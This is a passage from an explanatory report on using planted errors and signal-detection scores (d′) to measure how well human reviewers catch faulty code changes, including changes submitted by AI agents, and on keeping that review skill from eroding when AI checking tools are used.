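where *z* turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Someone who catches 65 percent of planted errors and objects to 5 percent of sound changes scores 0.39 + 1.64 = 2.03. Someone who catches 80 percent but objects to 20 percent of sound changes scores 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. The second reviewer catches more, but he is worse at telling faulty changes from sound ones. When false alarms are rare, it takes many sound changes to measure their rate. In Gan and Gan's example, raising the number of sound items from 100 to 400 cuts the standard error of *d′* from 0.25 to 0.16.

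The same test can show whether an AI assistant is weakening its users' judgement. In Gan and Gan's model, the squared *d′* values of independent sources of evidence add up to the square of their combined *d′*. If reviewers alone catch 50 percent of errors and the assistant alone catches 80 percent, both with 5 percent false alarms, the two together should catch about 91 percent at the same false-alarm rate. If together they catch only 80 percent, the reviewers are adding nothing, which may be because they defer to the assistant or because they find only errors that it also finds. A company could check for this by testing reviewers with and without the assistant, and scoring the assistant alone on the same changes.

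A catch rate covers only the kinds of error that someone planted. A team that finds nine in ten wrong boundaries may still miss most tests that expect the wrong price, and it can't plant mistakes that no one has thought of. Omissions are harder to plant than wrong numbers, because the programmer has to remove a piece of the work and every mention of it. They are still worth planting, since Litvak's results suggest that AI reviewers won't catch omissions that a person misses. When customers or colleagues later discover a real error, the team can plant similar ones in future trials.

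Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by making faulty work more common. If the shop's agents submit 30 changes a week and 4 percent are faulty, a reviewer sees about one faulty change a week. Adding two planted errors a week would raise the faulty share to 10 percent. The evidence that a higher share of faults reduces misses comes from the laboratory search for letters. Extra objections to sound changes could offset some of the benefit.

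Gan and Gan point to the rules for nuclear reactor operators as a model for keeping up reviewers' skill. Operators must take an operating test every year and work a minimum number of shifts. Those who work too few shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision before they work independently again. A company could similarly require reviewers to check some changes without AI help, test reviewers on planted errors, and have a colleague work alongside anyone whose score drops too low. Gan and Gan would base the minimum amount of practice on the catch rate the company needs, not on a number of hours.

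They also propose a trial to find out whether automated checking erodes that skill. Teams would receive a checking tool in random order, and researchers would regularly test them without it, using planted errors where real ones are too rare. Some randomly chosen teams would get extra training to replace the practice they lost. The trial would have to run for a long time or pool many reviewers to detect a gradual loss of skill.
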